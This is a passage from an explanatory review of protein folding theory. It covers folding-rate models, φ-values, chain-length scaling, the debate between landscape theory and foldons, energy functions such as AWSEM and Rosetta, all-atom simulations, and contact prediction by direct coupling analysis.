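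For 18 two-state proteins, the model's calculated folding rates had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured rates. Contact order's correlation on the same proteins was only 0.64, which suggests that a correlation from twelve proteins can overstate the strength of a relationship. The model also gave roughly the right rate for a 16-residue fragment that folds into a hairpin, whereas extrapolating from relative contact order gave a rate almost 10⁸ times too slow. Using contact order without dividing by chain length reduced that error to about 30-fold.

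The calculation needs the contacts in the protein's native structure, a contact strength for each protein, and three numbers shared by all the proteins (two entropy costs and a diffusion constant). Muñoz and Eaton adjusted each protein's contact strength until the model matched its measured stability, and chose the shared numbers to fit the folding rates. Some of the agreement therefore comes from fitting, but adjusting three shared numbers gives limited freedom to match 18 different rates. Measured stability alone could not have predicted the rates well, because its correlation with them was only 0.25 in this set.

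The model also produced the expected extra minimum in the free energy of several proteins known to fold through an intermediate, a partly folded state that lasts long enough to detect. But it suggested possible intermediates for three proteins that experimenters had classed as two-state. Later versions of this type of model still start from a three-dimensional structure (Ooka, Liu and Arai, 2022, *The Wako-Saitô-Muñoz-Eaton Model for Predicting Protein Folding and Dynamics*).

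### Gō models and φ-values

A rate is a single number, and a model can get it right for the wrong reasons. The biochemist Alan Fersht and his colleagues developed a more detailed test, which uses mutations to find out which parts of a protein have formed at the top of the folding barrier. They change one residue, then measure how much the change alters the height of the barrier and how much it alters the stability of the folded protein. The φ-value is the ratio of the two:

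φ = ΔΔG‡ / ΔΔG°, where ΔΔG‡ = −RT ln(k_mutant / k_original)

Each k is a folding rate, and R is the gas constant. Suppose a mutation makes the folded protein 1 kilocalorie per mole less stable at room temperature. If folding becomes 5.4 times slower, the barrier has risen by the same amount and φ is 1, so the residue's native contacts have already formed at the barrier. If the rate stays the same, φ is 0, and the residue's surroundings are probably still unfolded. Most values fall in between and are harder to interpret. A φ-value of 0.5 could mean that a contact is half formed in every molecule, or fully formed in half of them.

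Structure-based models, often called Gō models after Nobuhiro Gō, can predict these patterns. The version in Clementi, Nymeyer and Onuchic (2000), *Topological and energetic factors*, reduces each residue to one bead. Pairs of beads that touch in the native structure attract each other with equal strength, and all other pairs only repel. This removes nearly all the frustration from conflicting energies, so the order in which contacts form depends on the shape of the native structure and the connectivity of the chain. If chemical differences between residues controlled that order, the model's φ-values should match the measured ones much less closely.

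Clementi and colleagues simulated five proteins and selected the conformations at the top of each barrier. To imitate a mutation, they removed one native contact. In chymotrypsin inhibitor 2, a protein of 64 residues, the model correctly predicted that the helix and a small core are largely formed at the barrier, while most of the outer strands are unformed. In the SH3 domain of the protein src, two neighbouring turns formed first, as in the experiments. The SH3 domains of src and another protein, α-spectrin, share only about 30 per cent of their residues, but their φ-values at matching positions are highly correlated, which supports the idea that shape matters more than sequence.

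The three larger proteins fold through intermediates, and the Gō models produced intermediates for all of them. The model of ribonuclease H, an enzyme of 155 residues, formed the contacts of its first helix early and docked its fifth helix last, which agrees with experiments. The model of the bacterial protein CheY became trapped in a state where the wrong part of the chain had folded first. The model has no attractive non-native contacts, so the trap must come from the geometry of the chain.

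The main failure was in barnase, an enzyme of 110 residues. Experiments show that its first helix packs against the rest of the protein early on, but the model missed this. Clementi and colleagues suggest that the model leaves out strong stabilising interactions in this region. They compared patterns region by region and did not expect the models to give the right barrier heights. *Simple theory of protein folding kinetics* (2010) presents a model in which the folding mechanism can shift dramatically with the strength of non-native contacts. Gō models leave out these attractions by design, so their success suggests only that such contacts have little effect on the proteins where the models work.

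### Chain length

Several theories predict how folding time grows with the number of residues, N, without using the protein's structure, but they disagree about the formula.

Thirumalai (2014), in *Universal relations in the self-assembly of proteins and RNA*, argues that the folding barrier grows as the square root of the chain length N. Oily residues favour a compact chain, while charged and polar ones favour an extended chain, so the barrier is a sum of many positive and negative contributions. The spread of such a sum grows as √N, which gives a folding time proportional to e^(α√N), where α is a constant. This assumes that the contributions largely cancel, since otherwise the barrier would grow in proportion to N. For RNA, a fit to folding rates spanning seven orders of magnitude gave an exponent of 0.46 for N, close to the predicted 0.5.

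*Chain length scaling of protein folding time* (1996) uses simulations of simplified chains to propose a weaker dependence of folding time on chain length N. If folding starts from a small nucleus that stays the same size in longer proteins, the free-energy barrier rises mainly because a longer loop has to close around the nucleus. This increase is only logarithmic in the loop's length, so the folding time grows as a power of N. Other theories predict that the folding time grows exponentially with N or as e^(αN^(2/3)).

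Lane and Pande (2013), in *Inferring the Rate-Length Law of Protein Folding*, compared all four formulas with measured folding times, which ranged from 0.2 microseconds to about 1,000 seconds. Each formula predicted the folding times of about two thirds of the proteins to within a factor of 20. The power law fitted best. The data were about 1,600 times more likely under it than under the exponential formula, but only 8 times more likely than under the square-root formula.

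Lane and Pande then checked which folding times would be plausible in a cell, where a protein that folds too slowly is likely to clump with others. The power law implied almost unreasonably fast folding, and the other formulas did better on this test. They concluded that none of the four formulas was clearly best, and that a theory gains little support merely from predicting one of them.

With their fitted constants, the four formulas predict that a 500-residue protein folds about 6,000, 900,000, 5 million or 100 million times more slowly than a 100-residue protein. Measurements on a few large proteins that fold unaided could therefore distinguish between the formulas, but most of the data came from chains of 30 to 300 residues.

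The fitted constants also help explain why Plaxco, Simons and Baker found no effect of length. Their proteins had 63 to 104 residues, and over this range the formulas predict only a 7-fold to 15-fold difference in folding rate, which is less than the scatter around each formula. Topology distinguishes the folding rates of small proteins of similar length, but length matters over a wide range of sizes.

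Levinthal's paradox would not return even if folding time grew exponentially with chain length. In the fitted exponential formula, each extra residue makes folding about 5 per cent slower, whereas each extra link would triple the time needed for a blind search through three states per link. The claim that natural proteins avoid a blind search is therefore much better supported than any particular formula for how folding time grows.

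Thirumalai gives another prediction that depends only on a protein's length, N. Longer proteins should fold more abruptly as the temperature falls, with the sharpness of the transition growing as N^(1 + γ). The constant γ, about 1.22, comes from the physics of chains that cannot cross themselves, so the exponent is about 2.2. Thirumalai reports that experiments on a number of proteins agree.

### Folding without a barrier

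Landscape theory also implies that the folding barrier can disappear. Making the native structure more stable tilts the free-energy curve towards it, and with enough tilt a chain can fold without waiting for a rare fluctuation. Folding then reaches a maximum rate set by how fast the chain can rearrange itself. A simplified version of Muñoz and Eaton's calculation puts this maximum at about 70,000 folding events per second, or one every 14 microseconds. They also cite an estimate that the maximum is below a million per second.

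With the limit of 70,000, the measured rate of the λ-repressor fragment implies a barrier of only about 3 times the thermal energy, compared with about 13 for muscle acylphosphatase. Making the fragment more stable should therefore be one of the easier ways to remove a barrier. The chemist Martin Gruebele's laboratory made faster-folding versions of it and in 2003 reported microsecond signals that it attributed to folding with little or no barrier.

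A year earlier, Muñoz's group had reported that BBL, a natural domain of about 40 residues, folds without a barrier. Different measurements gave different unfolding temperatures, whereas all-or-none folding should give the same temperature in each. Fersht's group disputed the claim and found all-or-none behaviour in its own version of the domain. The general prediction is well motivated, but it can be hard to establish, even by experiment, whether a particular natural protein lacks a barrier.

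### Predictions and their inputs

| Prediction | Success | Input |
|---|---|---|
| Folding rate from contact order | Correlation of 0.81 for 12 proteins and 0.64 for 18 | Native structure |
| Folding rate from the Muñoz and Eaton model | Correlation of 0.85 for 18 proteins | Native structure, measured stability of each protein, three shared constants fitted to the rates |
| Parts formed at the barrier, from Gō models | Broad agreement for five proteins, but wrong for the first helix of barnase | Native structure |
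| Growth of folding time with length | About two thirds of proteins within a factor of 20, with no clear choice among four formulas | Chain length, constants fitted to the rates |
| Sharper folding transitions in longer proteins | Agreement reported for a number of proteins | Chain length |
| No barrier if the native structure is stable enough | Reported for some small proteins, disputed for BBL | General landscape parameters |

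Every successful prediction in the table that distinguishes between proteins of the same length uses the native structure as an input. The predictions that need no structure describe whole classes of proteins. For example, a formula based only on length gives the same value for all proteins of the same length.

These tests were about how a chain folds, so it was reasonable to take the native structure as given. But a calculation that starts from a protein's native contacts already contains most of what structure prediction has to produce, so a correlation of 0.85 with measured folding rates is no evidence that the theory could have found the structures.

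### Funnels or foldons?

Early researchers pictured folding as a series of definite steps through partly folded intermediates. Landscape theory replaced this with many routes down a funnel-shaped energy landscape. The biophysicists Walter Englander and Leland Mayne argue instead that a protein folds along one defined pathway, in units of about 20 to 30 residues called foldons.

Their evidence comes from hydrogen exchange, in which some hydrogen atoms along a protein's backbone swap places with hydrogen from the surrounding water unless folded structure shields them. In the version that Bustamante and colleagues describe, experimenters start with a protein that carries deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, in these positions. They let it begin folding in ordinary water, stop the reaction at different times, cut up the chain and weigh the pieces. Pieces that folded early keep more of their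 deuterium. Cytochrome c, a protein that carries electrons, formed the same intermediates in the same order every time. Experiments on ribonuclease H led to similar conclusions.

Bustamante and colleagues give further arguments for foldons. Circular permutants often reach the original native structure, as expected if the cut leaves the folding units intact. Foldons would also explain why experiments that change one residue at a time have not revealed simple folding rules, and why the same small motifs recur throughout the Protein Data Bank. They also object that a chain with many possible routes should often get stuck in a low-energy trap with few native contacts, and so rarely reach the native structure.

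William Eaton, who co-developed the Muñoz and Eaton model, and Peter Wolynes replied to Englander and Mayne in a 2017 letter, *Theory, simulations, and experiments show that proteins fold by multiple pathways*. The landscape account still allows for some order, since it expects the many early routes to narrow to a few near the end. Onuchic and colleagues argued in 1997 that these late steps depend strongly on details of the sequence, which could explain why early experiments found such varied behaviour.

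The objection about traps applies to a rugged landscape without a strong slope, but not to a minimally frustrated one. Even on a funnelled landscape, folding can be more likely to start in some regions than in others. The Gō model of ribonuclease H, for example, has a strongly funnelled landscape but forms some regions well before others because of the protein's shape. Finding that regions form in the same order in every experiment therefore does not rule out a funnel.

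The experiments are harder to reconcile with many folding routes if nearly every molecule passes through the same intermediates. Hydrogen exchange detects regions stable enough to shield their hydrogens, so it could miss varied routes taken before the first stable intermediate forms. It is good evidence of a preferred order once stable pieces exist, at least in the few proteins studied this way.

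The two ideas can also be combined. Schafer, Hoffman and colleagues (2012), in *Discrete Kinetic Models from Funneled Energy Landscape Simulations*, divided a designed protein into foldons and used them to sort the conformations from a funnelled simulation into discrete states. Bustamante and colleagues judged in 2025 that the dispute over whether foldons always form in one order was unresolved.

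### Does the funnel rule anything out?

Another complaint is that the funnel picture rules out very little. With enough bumps and side valleys, a drawing of a funnel can accommodate fast folding, slow folding, one route or many. The history of the theory gives this complaint some support, including the disagreement before 1998 over whether local contacts slow folding or speed it up. Lane and Pande also note that Wolynes had proposed that folding time might grow with length according to any of the four formulas, depending on conditions. A measurement that matched any one of them could not count strongly against that proposal.

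The theory consists of more than the funnel drawing. Researchers can estimate its parameters, such as the ratio of Tf to Tg, and according to the theory, a chain with a low ratio should fold slowly or get stuck. Funnelled models of specific proteins can also fail, as the barnase calculation did when it left the first helix unpacked. If evolution had not reduced frustration in natural proteins, Gō models should have failed far more often. Ferreiro and colleagues defend the mathematical theory in a similar way, since it provides numerical criteria for frustration and has led to methods for predicting structures. But they add that these criteria would be rigorous only for infinitely large proteins. For real proteins the criteria are approximations, so when a prediction fails, it can be hard to tell whether the theory or the approximation is wrong.

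## Why did landscape theory not predict particular structures?

Landscape theory describes the distribution of energies among a chain's conformations, but it doesn't assign energies to particular conformations. If someone reassigned all the energies among the conformations at random, the folding temperature Tf and the glass temperature Tg would stay the same, but a different conformation would have the lowest energy. A researcher could therefore know exactly how low the energy of a protein's native structure is without knowing what the structure looks like.

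Predicting a protein's structure requires an energy function, a formula that computes a conformation's energy from its coordinates. The function must be accurate enough to give the native structure a lower energy than its closest competitors. Prediction also requires a search method that can find the native structure among all the possible ones. Landscape theory provides neither directly, but physicists did use it to build energy functions for prediction, with some success.

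### How accurate the energies have to be

A folded protein is stable by only a few kilocalories per mole, so small errors in calculated energies matter. In a protein with 60 hydrogen bonds, a 10 per cent error in their strength would total 6 to 24 kilocalories per mole, which could exceed that margin. Part of the error cancels because an unfolded chain forms hydrogen bonds with water, but the strength of those bonds has to be calculated accurately too.

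More computing power can't correct a simulation that uses inaccurate forces. In Physics Today's *Deep learning opens up protein science's next frontiers* (2021), Ken Dill says that a bigger computer "just gives the wrong answers a lot faster". *Systematic Validation of Protein Force Fields against Experimental Data* adds that folding rearranges the whole chain, so small errors in a single term, such as the energy of twisting the backbone, can build up.

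Schafer and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that an energy function would have to be nearly perfect only if native structures were just a few units of thermal energy below their competitors. In a minimally frustrated protein, they argue, the accuracy needed doesn't increase with chain length. This follows from the random energy model, in which independent errors in the contact energies act like extra ruggedness and lower the apparent energy of the best competing structure by an amount proportional to chain length. The energy gap between the native structure and its competitors also grows in proportion to length, so the native structure can remain the lowest in energy despite the errors. In a random chain, the lowest few conformations stay close in energy however long the chain is, while the errors keep growing.

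The same model gives a rough estimate of how much error a prediction can tolerate. In the earlier example of a 60-residue chain with Tf/Tg = 1.6, the native structure lies 9.4ΔE below the mean and the best competitor 8.5ΔE below it. If the energy function adds a random error with standard deviation σ to each non-native conformation, the best competitor appears to lie 8.5 × √(ΔE² + σ²) below the mean. The native structure then still has the lowest energy only if σ is less than about half of ΔE. That is about 2.6 units of thermal energy, or 1.6 kilocalories per mole, roughly the strength of one hydrogen bond. This estimate, inferred from the model's formulas, is probably too strict, because the model ignores conformations that closely resemble the native structure, and predicting one of those is still useful.

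The number of competing structures also matters. The easiest form of prediction is threading, which fits a sequence onto each structure in a list and picks the best match. For a list of 4,000 structures, about the number known in 1997, the lowest-energy competitor would lie about 4.1ΔE below the mean. For the e³⁶ compact conformations of the 60-residue chain, it would lie 8.5ΔE below. An energy function that put the native structure 6ΔE below the mean would therefore succeed at threading but fail when the chain could take any compact shape. Schafer and colleagues rank assembling fragments of known structures between these two in difficulty.

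A method for prediction doesn't have to copy nature's energies, however. It only needs to put the native structure far enough below everything else.

### Storing known structures in an energy function

In 1989 Mark Friedrichs and Peter Wolynes built an energy function out of known protein structures. They borrowed the idea from the physicist John Hopfield's neural network, a set of two-state units that can store patterns. The network's energy is a sum over pairs of units, as in a spin glass, but the stored patterns determine the strengths of the connections. Each pattern becomes a low point in the energy, so a network that starts from a damaged pattern tends to settle into the complete one.

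The associative memory energy function stores protein structures in a similar way. Onuchic and colleagues give it as

E = V₀ − Σ_μ Σ_(i<j) γ_ij^μ × θ(r_ij − r_i′j′^μ)

V₀ keeps the chain realistic, for instance by stopping atoms from overlapping. Each μ is a known protein, called a memory. r_ij is the distance between residues i and j in the target chain, and r_i′j′^μ is the distance between the corresponding residues in the memory. The function θ is a bell curve that peaks when the two distances match, and γ_ij^μ is larger when the two pairs of residues are more alike. The energy is therefore low when the chain reproduces distances from proteins with similar residues.

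Each memory creates a small funnel towards its own structure. If the memories most similar to the target have similar structures, their funnels combine into one. If their structures conflict, the landscape becomes rugged and the result depends on where the search starts.

An early test used rubredoxin, a small electron-carrying protein, from one species of bacterium. The energy function contained 80 structures, including a rubredoxin from another species whose sequence differs at half of its positions. The method recovered the fold, but this is closer to recall than to discovery, because the function already contained a very similar structure. Onuchic and colleagues report that, with simple rules for similarity, the function could hold a large number of structures, but still too few for useful predictions.

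Later versions sometimes did better than recall. In 1998 the structure predicted for a calcium-binding protein was closer to the native one than the structure of any relative in the database. Schafer and colleagues explain that this depended on which amino acids were treated as similar, and that intuition was not a good enough guide to that choice.

### Learning energies by maximizing Tf/Tg

In 1992, Richard Goldstein, Zaida Luthey-Schulten and Wolynes calculated the interaction strengths in their energy function instead of relying on intuition. The function is a weighted sum, E = Σ γᵢφᵢ. Each φᵢ measures how much of one kind of interaction a conformation contains, such as the number of contacts between two given types of amino acid, and each γᵢ is the strength of that interaction. They chose the strengths to make Tf/Tg as large as possible.

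The calculation needs a set of proteins with known structures and a set of decoys, which are wrong conformations for the same sequences. Two statistics summarize them:

Aᵢ = ⟨φᵢ⟩ − φᵢ(native)

Bᵢⱼ = ⟨φᵢφⱼ⟩ − ⟨φᵢ⟩⟨φⱼ⟩

The angle brackets are averages over the decoys. A records how the native structure differs from the decoys in each kind of interaction, and B records how much the interactions vary among the decoys, and how they vary together. The depth of the native structure is then δE = A·γ, and the ruggedness is given by ΔE² = γ·Bγ. Because Tf/Tg rises with δE/ΔE, the quantity to maximize is

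R = A·γ / √(γ·Bγ)

Setting the derivative with respect to each γᵢ to zero gives A = (A·γ / γ·Bγ) × Bγ. The fraction is only a number, and multiplying every strength by the same positive number leaves R unchanged, so the solution is

γ ∝ B⁻¹A

In an example with two kinds of interaction, A = (2, 1) and B has 4 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Equal strengths give R = 3/√4.5, or about 1.41. The formula makes the second interaction four times as strong as the first, which raises R to √3, or about 1.73. The second interaction favours the native structure less, but it gets more strength because it varies much less among the decoys. Statisticians use the same formula, called Fisher's linear discriminant, to separate two groups of data.

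This is a learning procedure in which landscape theory provides the quantity to maximize and known structures determine the parameter values. Onuchic and colleagues note its mathematical parallels with theories of learning in neural networks. The problem has a single best solution, so the fitting itself can't get stuck on a worse one.

The difficult part is choosing the decoys. No list contains every wrong structure, so it isn't enough to find interaction strengths that put each native structure just below the listed ones in energy. Maximizing R uses the statistics of a sample of decoys to estimate how low in energy the unsampled ones are. The simplest way to make decoys is to shuffle the sequence while keeping the structure, but this creates unrealistic ones, such as membrane proteins with charged residues in the oily part of the membrane. A better method simulates folding with the current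 energy function, collects the wrong structures, recalculates the strengths and repeats until they stop changing. Researchers also discard combinations of interactions that the sample covers too poorly.

Earlier methods estimated contact energies from how often pairs of amino acids touch in known structures, without considering the alternative structures that compete with the native one. These energies were often good enough for threading, but in one test that used them to fold chains on a grid, the resulting structures had only about 30 per cent of the native contacts.

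Two components, which mostly separate oily residues from water-loving ones, are enough to reconstruct the most famous of these earlier tables, by Sanzo Miyazawa and Robert Jernigan. Schafer and colleagues needed about ten to reconstruct each table of contact energies in their own optimized model. Hydrophobicity explains much about why proteins are stable, but selecting one structure over another also depends on other chemical differences between residues.

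### AWSEM

The associative memory functions developed into AWSEM, the Associative memory, Water mediated, Structure and Energy Model, which Davtyan, Schafer and colleagues introduced in *AWSEM-MD* (2012). The model represents each residue by three atoms and replaces the surrounding water with average effects. Schafer and colleagues attribute most of the saving in computing time to leaving out the water.

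The same contact energies apply to every protein. They are listed in three tables, one for residues that touch directly, one for residues that interact through water, and one for residues that interact through the protein in between. With 20 amino acids, each table has 210 distinct entries, or 630 in total. Other terms describe hydrogen bonds and how deeply each type of residue tends to sit inside the protein. The memories now influence only stretches of about nine residues or fewer, and they come from fragments of known structures with similar local sequences.

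To make a prediction, the program starts from an extended chain and cools it slowly, a method called simulated annealing. Schafer and colleagues tested it on several proteins after excluding all the proteins' relatives from the memories. For the smallest protein, part of a viral protein called the 434 repressor, the best structure had a backbone nearly identical to the native one. For the largest, the iron-storage protein ferritin, the best structure had the right general shape but contained errors in its local structure and in how its helices packed.

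These results make the method look better than it would be in a real prediction, because the researchers picked the best structure by comparing every one the simulations visited with the known structure. This shows that the search can reach a good structure, but someone who doesn't know the answer has to choose by energy and may choose wrongly.

David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington designed the protein Top7 with a fold not known in nature. In simulations with the AWSEM energy function, the best structure for Top7 had a root-mean-square deviation of 2.1 ångströms, which is roughly the typical distance between its atoms and their correct positions after aligning the two structures. But the simulations also found several structures of similar energy in which strands had paired with the wrong partners. Schafer and colleagues think these may correspond to real traps, since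 experiments suggest that Top7 folds in a complicated way. If so, the energy function has correctly reproduced some of the protein's frustration, but it still doesn't clearly identify the native structure.

Predictions were worse for S6, a natural protein with similar helices and strands in a different order. Schafer and colleagues attribute this mainly to an incorrect prediction of which residues form helices and strands, which the model takes as an input. An earlier version without any information from local sequences gave significantly worse predictions for helical proteins. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Protein Folding and Structure Prediction from the Ground Up II*, obtained the local information from all-atom simulations of segments of the protein, which shows that it can be derived from physics with more computation.

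The record in blind tests is mixed. At CASP5 in 2002, the Wolynes group used a predecessor of AWSEM to produce one of the best models submitted for one target, a small helical protein. By CASP13 in 2018, the group had added templates and information from related sequences (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2020, *Protein Structure Prediction in CASP13 Using AWSEM-Suite*). A review, *Recent advances in machine learning and coarse-grained potentials for biomolecular simulations*, rates AWSEM's CASP performance as strong, particularly with these additions.

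### Rosetta

Rosetta, a program from Baker's laboratory, also searches for a low-energy conformation, but it builds the chain from short fragments of known structures. It repeatedly replaces one stretch of the chain with another fragment and uses an energy function to decide whether to keep the change. The fragments already have realistic local shapes, so the program doesn't have to compute them from the forces between atoms.

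This saves a great deal of searching, and Schafer and colleagues credit fragment methods with high-quality predictions, particularly for small proteins. But once the chain has collapsed, moving a large rigid fragment usually makes atoms collide, and the program has difficulty making small adjustments, such as sliding one strand along another. A good energy function then doesn't help much, because the search can't reach the structures to which it assigns low energy.

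Rosetta was part of many of the best CASP entries. *Machine learning for protein folding and dynamics* (Noé, De Fabritiis and Clementi, 2019) describes the typical workflow as stitching together pieces of known structures and then refining them with a method such as Rosetta. The differences between the top groups were small, and progress was incremental. Physics Today reports that scores on the hardest targets were stuck at around 40 out of 100 before 2018, where a random guess might score below 20. A score of 70 corresponds to the right overall fold. These scores are for whole workflows, so they are only a rough guide to Rosetta's own accuracy.

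### All-atom simulation

Another approach simulates every atom of the protein and the surrounding water, without using memories or fragments. The energy function, or force field, describes the bonds, electric charges and short-range forces between atoms. The simulation repeatedly calculates the forces and updates the atoms' positions in steps of about 2 femtoseconds (2 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds), so one millisecond takes about 500 billion steps.

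For decades, simulations of this type were too slow to test whether the forces were right. *When fast is better* reports that the first to reach a microsecond, by Yong Duan and Peter Kollman, followed a small fragment of the protein villin. The chain collapsed and formed helices but did not fold completely.

David Shaw's laboratory then built Anton, a computer designed only for such simulations. According to *Combined approaches from physics, statistics, and computer science*, it was at least ten times faster than conventional machines. Lindorff-Larsen, Piana and colleagues (2011), in *How fast-folding proteins fold*, used it to simulate 12 small proteins of varied structure with a single force field. Each run lasted between 100 microseconds and 1 millisecond, for a total of about 8 milliseconds, and the chains folded or unfolded over 400 times. For eight of the 12 proteins, the structure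 most typical of the folded state was within 2 ångströms RMSD of the experimental one, which is a harder test than picking the closest structure after the fact.

The success doesn't depend on one force field. *Folding of Fourteen Small Proteins with a Residue Specific Force Field* (2014) reports that a variety of small proteins, from a set that included the same 12, folded to their native structures with a different force field. This force field isn't based purely on physics, because it reproduces the shapes that each amino acid takes in known structures. The study used replica exchange, which runs copies of the simulation at different temperatures and swaps them between temperatures, so that a trapped copy can escape at a higher one.

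Schafer and colleagues also cite an analysis of all-atom folding simulations that agrees quantitatively with minimal frustration. This is good evidence for landscape theory, because nobody built a funnel into the force field. But the simulations found the structures through a very long search using the forces, not by applying the theory.

The proteins in these studies are among the easiest to simulate, because the researchers chose them for folding fast. Muscle acylphosphatase takes more than 4 seconds to fold, so simulating it folding once would require at least 500 times as much simulated time as the entire Anton study.

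### Physics, search or data?

For small, fast-folding proteins, the main obstacle was the search through possible structures. Standard force fields could identify the native structure, or something close to it, once computers could run them for long enough. The force fields were still imperfect, since four of the 12 proteins did not come within 2 ångströms of the native structure. Whether the force fields are accurate enough for larger proteins is much less certain, because the search takes too long for researchers to test them.

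Simulations with simplified models such as AWSEM could reach good structures for proteins of moderate size, so the search was less of a problem. The remaining errors came from the energy function. For the protein Top7, wrong structures had about the same energy as the right one. For the protein S6, the local information was wrong. Leaving out most of the atoms and the water speeds up the search but also removes some of the physics that distinguishes the native structure.

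Data could make up for both problems. When AWSEM took its memories only from relatives of the target, its best structures came within a few ångströms of the best from MODELLER, a standard program that copies the structures of relatives. Davtyan and colleagues found that adding a few relatives to a mixed set of memories helped only marginally, so the information had to be specific to the protein. Sirovetz, Schafer and Wolynes (2017), in *Protein structure prediction*, kept the AWSEM force field and improved its predictions by adding likely contacts between residues, inferred from coevolution in related sequences. At CASP, Dill's group added uncertain contact information to all-atom simulations, which then predicted the structures of small proteins accurately.

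These experiments don't show whether the added data corrected the energies or helped the search, because a predicted contact both lowers the energy of the native structure and guides the chain towards it from far away. In the theory's terms, correct contacts increase δE, while wrong ones mostly add to ΔE, so a set of mostly correct contacts raises Tf/Tg for that protein. This is an inference, but it explains why information too unreliable to determine a structure by itself can still be very useful.

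The data also explain why researchers could disagree about whether the folding problem had been solved. *AWSEM-Suite*, a paper by the developers of that prediction server, states that landscape theory solved the underlying physics, but that matching a sequence to its structure remains a practical challenge. The theory could explain why natural proteins have one deep energy minimum and how to fit an energy function that has one. But the general energy functions it helped to fit were too imprecise to pick out the right structure reliably, and the most effective correction was information about each particular protein. Much of that information was already available in the sequences of related proteins. By 2021 biologists knew the sequences of tens of millions of proteins from their genes, but had determined only about 180,000 structures.

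## How did learned models come to predict structures?

Accurate structure prediction came from neural networks trained on the sequences of related proteins and the structures in the Protein Data Bank. The sequences help because evolution leaves evidence of a protein's shape in them. Physicists first extracted much of this evidence with a statistical model originally developed for magnets. DeepMind's AlphaFold networks then learned to use it far better, and in 2020 the second version predicted most of its test structures almost as accurately as experiments do.

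### Correlated mutations

Related proteins usually have similar structures even when their sequences differ greatly. When two residues touch, a mutation in one can worsen their fit and make the protein less stable. A later mutation in the other can restore the fit. Positions that touch therefore tend to change together as a protein family evolves, a pattern biologists call coevolution.

Researchers look for it in a multiple sequence alignment, a table in which each row is one protein of the family and each column is one position in the chain. A simple measure is the mutual information between columns i and j:

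MI_ij = Σ f_ij(a, b) × ln [ f_ij(a, b) / (f_i(a) × f_j(b)) ]

Here f_i(a) is the fraction of sequences with amino acid a in column i, f_ij(a, b) is the fraction with a in column i and b in column j, and the sum runs over all pairs of amino acids. The result is zero if the two columns vary independently and positive otherwise.

Predictions from such correlations were poor for a long time. Researchers had tried to predict contacts from sequences since the early 1990s, but before CASP11, in 2014, typically fewer than 20 per cent of the contacts predicted at CASP were correct (Miyazawa, 2017, *Prediction of Structures and Interactions from Genome Information*).

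One reason is that correlations spread. If position A touches B, and B touches C, then A and C will tend to change together even if they are far apart. Suppose each position has two possible amino acids, equally common, and the correlation is 0.8 between A and B and 0.8 between B and C. If A and C affect each other only through B, their correlation is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Two other positions that touch but have a correlation of only 0.5 would rank below A and C in a list of likely contacts. Any measure computed from one pair of columns at a time has this problem.

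*Protein 3D Structure Computed from Evolutionary Sequence Variation* (Marks, Colwell and colleagues, 2011) lists other causes of misleading correlations. Small alignments produce chance correlations. Closely related species have similar sequences simply because they have had little time to diverge. Some positions that don't touch within one molecule also coevolve for real biological reasons, for instance because they touch between copies of the protein in a complex.

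### Direct coupling analysis

Direct coupling analysis separates direct from indirect correlations by modelling all the positions at once. It uses a Potts model, a relative of the spin glass in which each site can be in many states instead of two. The sites are the positions in the protein, and the 21 states are the 20 amino acids plus a gap, which marks a position missing from a sequence. The model gives every possible sequence of length L a probability:

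P(a₁, …, a_L) = (1/Z) × exp[ Σ_(i<j) e_ij(a_i, a_j) + Σ_i h_i(a_i) ]

The coupling e_ij(a, b) is high if amino acids a and b go well together at positions i and j. The term h_i(a) describes how much position i favours amino acid a, regardless of the amino acids at other positions. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is a Boltzmann distribution, like the one for a protein's conformations, but over sequences instead of shapes.

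Researchers choose the couplings so that the model reproduces the frequencies of single amino acids and of pairs in the alignment. Many probability distributions would do this, so they take the one with the maximum entropy, meaning the most even one that still fits the data. This adds no assumptions beyond the measured frequencies, and the resulting distribution must have the form above. Inferring interactions from correlations reverses the usual problem in physics, which is to calculate correlations from known interactions.

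The fitting is hard because Z is a sum over 21^L sequences, which is about 10¹³² for a protein of 100 residues. Martin Weigt and colleagues introduced direct coupling analysis in 2009 with an approximation that took about two days for 70 positions. Morcos, Pagnani and colleagues (2011), in *Direct-coupling analysis of residue co-evolution captures native contacts across many protein families*, made it 1,000 to 10,000 times faster by treating the couplings as weak. The landscape theorist José Onuchic was among the paper's authors. Their approximation reduces the fitting to inverting one matrix:

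e_ij(a, b) = −(C⁻¹)_ij(a, b), where C_ij(a, b) = f_ij(a, b) − f_i(a) × f_j(b)

In the example with positions A, B and C, the correlation matrix has 1 on the diagonal, 0.8 for the two touching pairs and 0.64 for A and C. The negative of its inverse has 2.22 for each touching pair and exactly 0 for A and C, so the indirect correlation disappears. The exact couplings for the touching pairs are 1.10, so the approximation roughly doubles their strength, but this doesn't matter much for ranking the pairs.

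A protein of 100 residues has 4,950 pairs of positions, each with 400 independent couplings, so the model must estimate nearly 2 million couplings from perhaps a few thousand sequences. To keep the calculation stable, Morcos and colleagues mixed the observed frequencies in equal parts with a uniform distribution. They also gave less weight to sequences more than 80 per cent identical to others in the alignment. They scored each pair of positions by its direct information, which is the mutual information the pair would have if only its own coupling connected it.

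They tested the method on 131 families of protein domains, mostly bacterial, each with over 1,000 sequences after this reweighting. They counted two residues as in contact if any of their atoms were within 8 ångströms of each other, and ignored pairs close together along the chain, which are easy to predict. On average, 84 per cent of the 20 highest-scoring pairs in each family were real contacts. The method's advantage over mutual information grew further down the list. When at least 70 per cent of the predictions had to be right, direct coupling analysis gave a median of 52 pairs per structure, compared with 5 for mutual information.

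These were favourable conditions, since most families had far fewer sequences than those tested. The 84 per cent figure also compares each family's predictions with whichever known structure matched them best, but the results were similar across all 856 available structures. Some of the apparent errors were real contacts between copies of the same protein. In one protein that forms a ring of seven copies, 17 of the top 20 pairs touched within a single copy, and the other three touched between neighbouring copies.

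### From contacts to structures

Marks and colleagues, who used the same fast method, tested whether a list of likely contacts contained enough information to fold a protein. They took 15 proteins of 48 to 258 residues and turned the highest-scoring pairs into approximate distances. They added predictions of which residues form helices and strands, then built structures with the methods that nuclear magnetic resonance laboratories use to turn measured distances into coordinates. They did not use known structures of related proteins or fragments of them.

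Marks and colleagues reported errors of 2.7 to 4.8 ångströms over at least two thirds of each protein. For Ras, a signalling protein of 161 residues, the top-ranked structure was 3.5 ångströms from the experimental one. The result for a domain of the protein spectrin was much worse than their summary implies, because its 4.0-ångström error covers only 47 of the domain's 108 residues. Most of the other predicted structures had roughly the right overall fold but lacked accurate atomic detail.

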